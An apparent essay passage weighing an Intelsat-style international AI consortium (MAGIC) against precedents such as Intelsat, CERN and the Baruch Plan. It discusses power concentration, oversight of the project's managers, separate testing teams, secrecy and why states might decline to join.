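Intelsat shows that states can jointly own a valuable technology and run it successfully, as MacAskill and Hadshar argue. But in its first years the United States held a share of about 61 per cent through the American company Comsat, which also managed the system from day to day. Important decisions needed the American vote plus only another 12.5 percentage points. Other countries accepted this partly because the United States had the rockets and the technology, and they negotiated a more equal arrangement that took effect in 1973. An AI project founded on similar terms might start as an American project with foreign shareholders, with no guarantee that they could later negotiate more equal terms.

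Intelsat also had no power to forbid competitors. A member planning a rival international system had to consult the others, but they could only make recommendations. In 1984 the United States decided to allow private rivals. A rival satellite network might take some of Intelsat's customers, but a rival AI project with weaker safeguards could defeat the purpose of the shared one. Intelsat is therefore a good model for sharing ownership but not for keeping everyone to the same safety rules.

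CERN fits in other ways, because it has experience running expensive equipment for many countries and has real authority over safety on its site. But its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An AI project that kept its model weights secret, or whose members wanted to use the models for defence, would break with these principles. CERN has also never been the only laboratory in its field. For many years its main competitor was Fermilab in the United States, whose Tevatron collider ran until 2011.

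The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for MAGIC. It was an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and no state could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted existing American bombs banned first and would not accept the loss of its veto, and the plan failed. This doesn't prove that a similar plan for AI would fail, but it's less encouraging than CERN.

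### Concentration of power

A single project could give whoever controlled it an extraordinary amount of power. Hadshar and colleagues made this objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), before she helped to write the Intelsat proposal. They thought the overall effect of merging the Western projects was very unclear but tentatively guessed that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each limits what the others can do. If a faction took over the only project, nobody else would have comparable AI systems with which to resist it.

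Supporters of an international project can reply that the realistic alternative may be one company or government with the same power and fewer people to answer to. MacAskill and Hadshar expect their model to bring major benefits to both America and its allies, compared with the United States acting alone. A cap on votes would also make it harder for one state to take control.

This is a good reply to the fear of a dominant state, but it is less convincing about the project's own managers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the member states might have formal authority while the managers had real authority, because the managers would know what the models could do. Intelsat had a similar problem, since Comsat was both its largest shareholder and its manager. Splitting control of the weights among several members would help, because no one could then run the models secretly. Inspectors who reported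 directly to the member states would also help.

MAGIC would also both build the most advanced models and decide whether they were safe, while outsiders able to build comparable models would be banned from doing so. NASA's Shuttle programme similarly approved its own exceptions, with poor results. A consortium without competitors would have less reason to hurry, but members that had paid tens of billions of euros might still press for results, as ITER's members did when they set schedules to suit political hopes.

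### One set of judgements, and the need for secrecy

If there were only one project, nobody outside it could repeat the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single research team can think of every useful test. Merging the teams might also give them the same suppliers, habits and blind spots.

A shared project could guard against this by keeping separate teams inside it. CERN built both ATLAS and CMS partly so that each could check the other's discoveries. An AI project might have two groups that develop their tests separately and don't see each other's results until both have finished. The director would have to keep the groups separate even if merging them would save money.

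Secrecy is harder to deal with. The MAGIC proposal insists on strong security with good reason, because anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can use them without the project's permission. But strong security also means that fewer people can find mistakes, and managers could use it to hide them. The Canadian institute's approach to disclosure is a partial solution. The project could publish the purpose and method of each test, every waiver and the length of every hold, while keeping the weights and hazardous details secret. Inspectors with clearance could check that the published record was complete.

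### Why states might refuse to join

The states with the strongest AI companies would have the most to lose from a binding project. The United States would have to let foreign governments vote on technology its own companies had developed. It has been wary of giving up control even in a network that issues only voluntary advice. An agreement between the United States and its allies would also leave out China, whose developers could continue their work.

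MacAskill and Hadshar propose making it worthwhile to join. Through Intelsat, the United States gained partners, money and a worldwide market, and other countries gained a service that they could not easily have built alone. An AI project could similarly offer members a share of the profits and access to the best models, which might well attract countries without a leading developer. The United States has less reason to join while American companies can raise the money and find foreign customers without the project.

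A member could also leave the project, taking with it everything its researchers had learned and possibly a copy of the weights. A state that left CERN couldn't take the collider with it, and its physicists would lose some of their access. An AI project could make leaving less attractive by keeping the weights on its own computers and spreading those computers across several countries, though a host government could still seize the ones on its territory.

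The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during the Cold War. In 1971 it and its allies founded a separate satellite network, Intersputnik, and the two systems operated side by side for decades. A ban like MAGIC's would not work if a rival AI project operated alongside it in this way. Members would have to persuade the outsider to join, cut off its supply of advanced chips or stop it some other way, and the proposal does not specify how they would do so.
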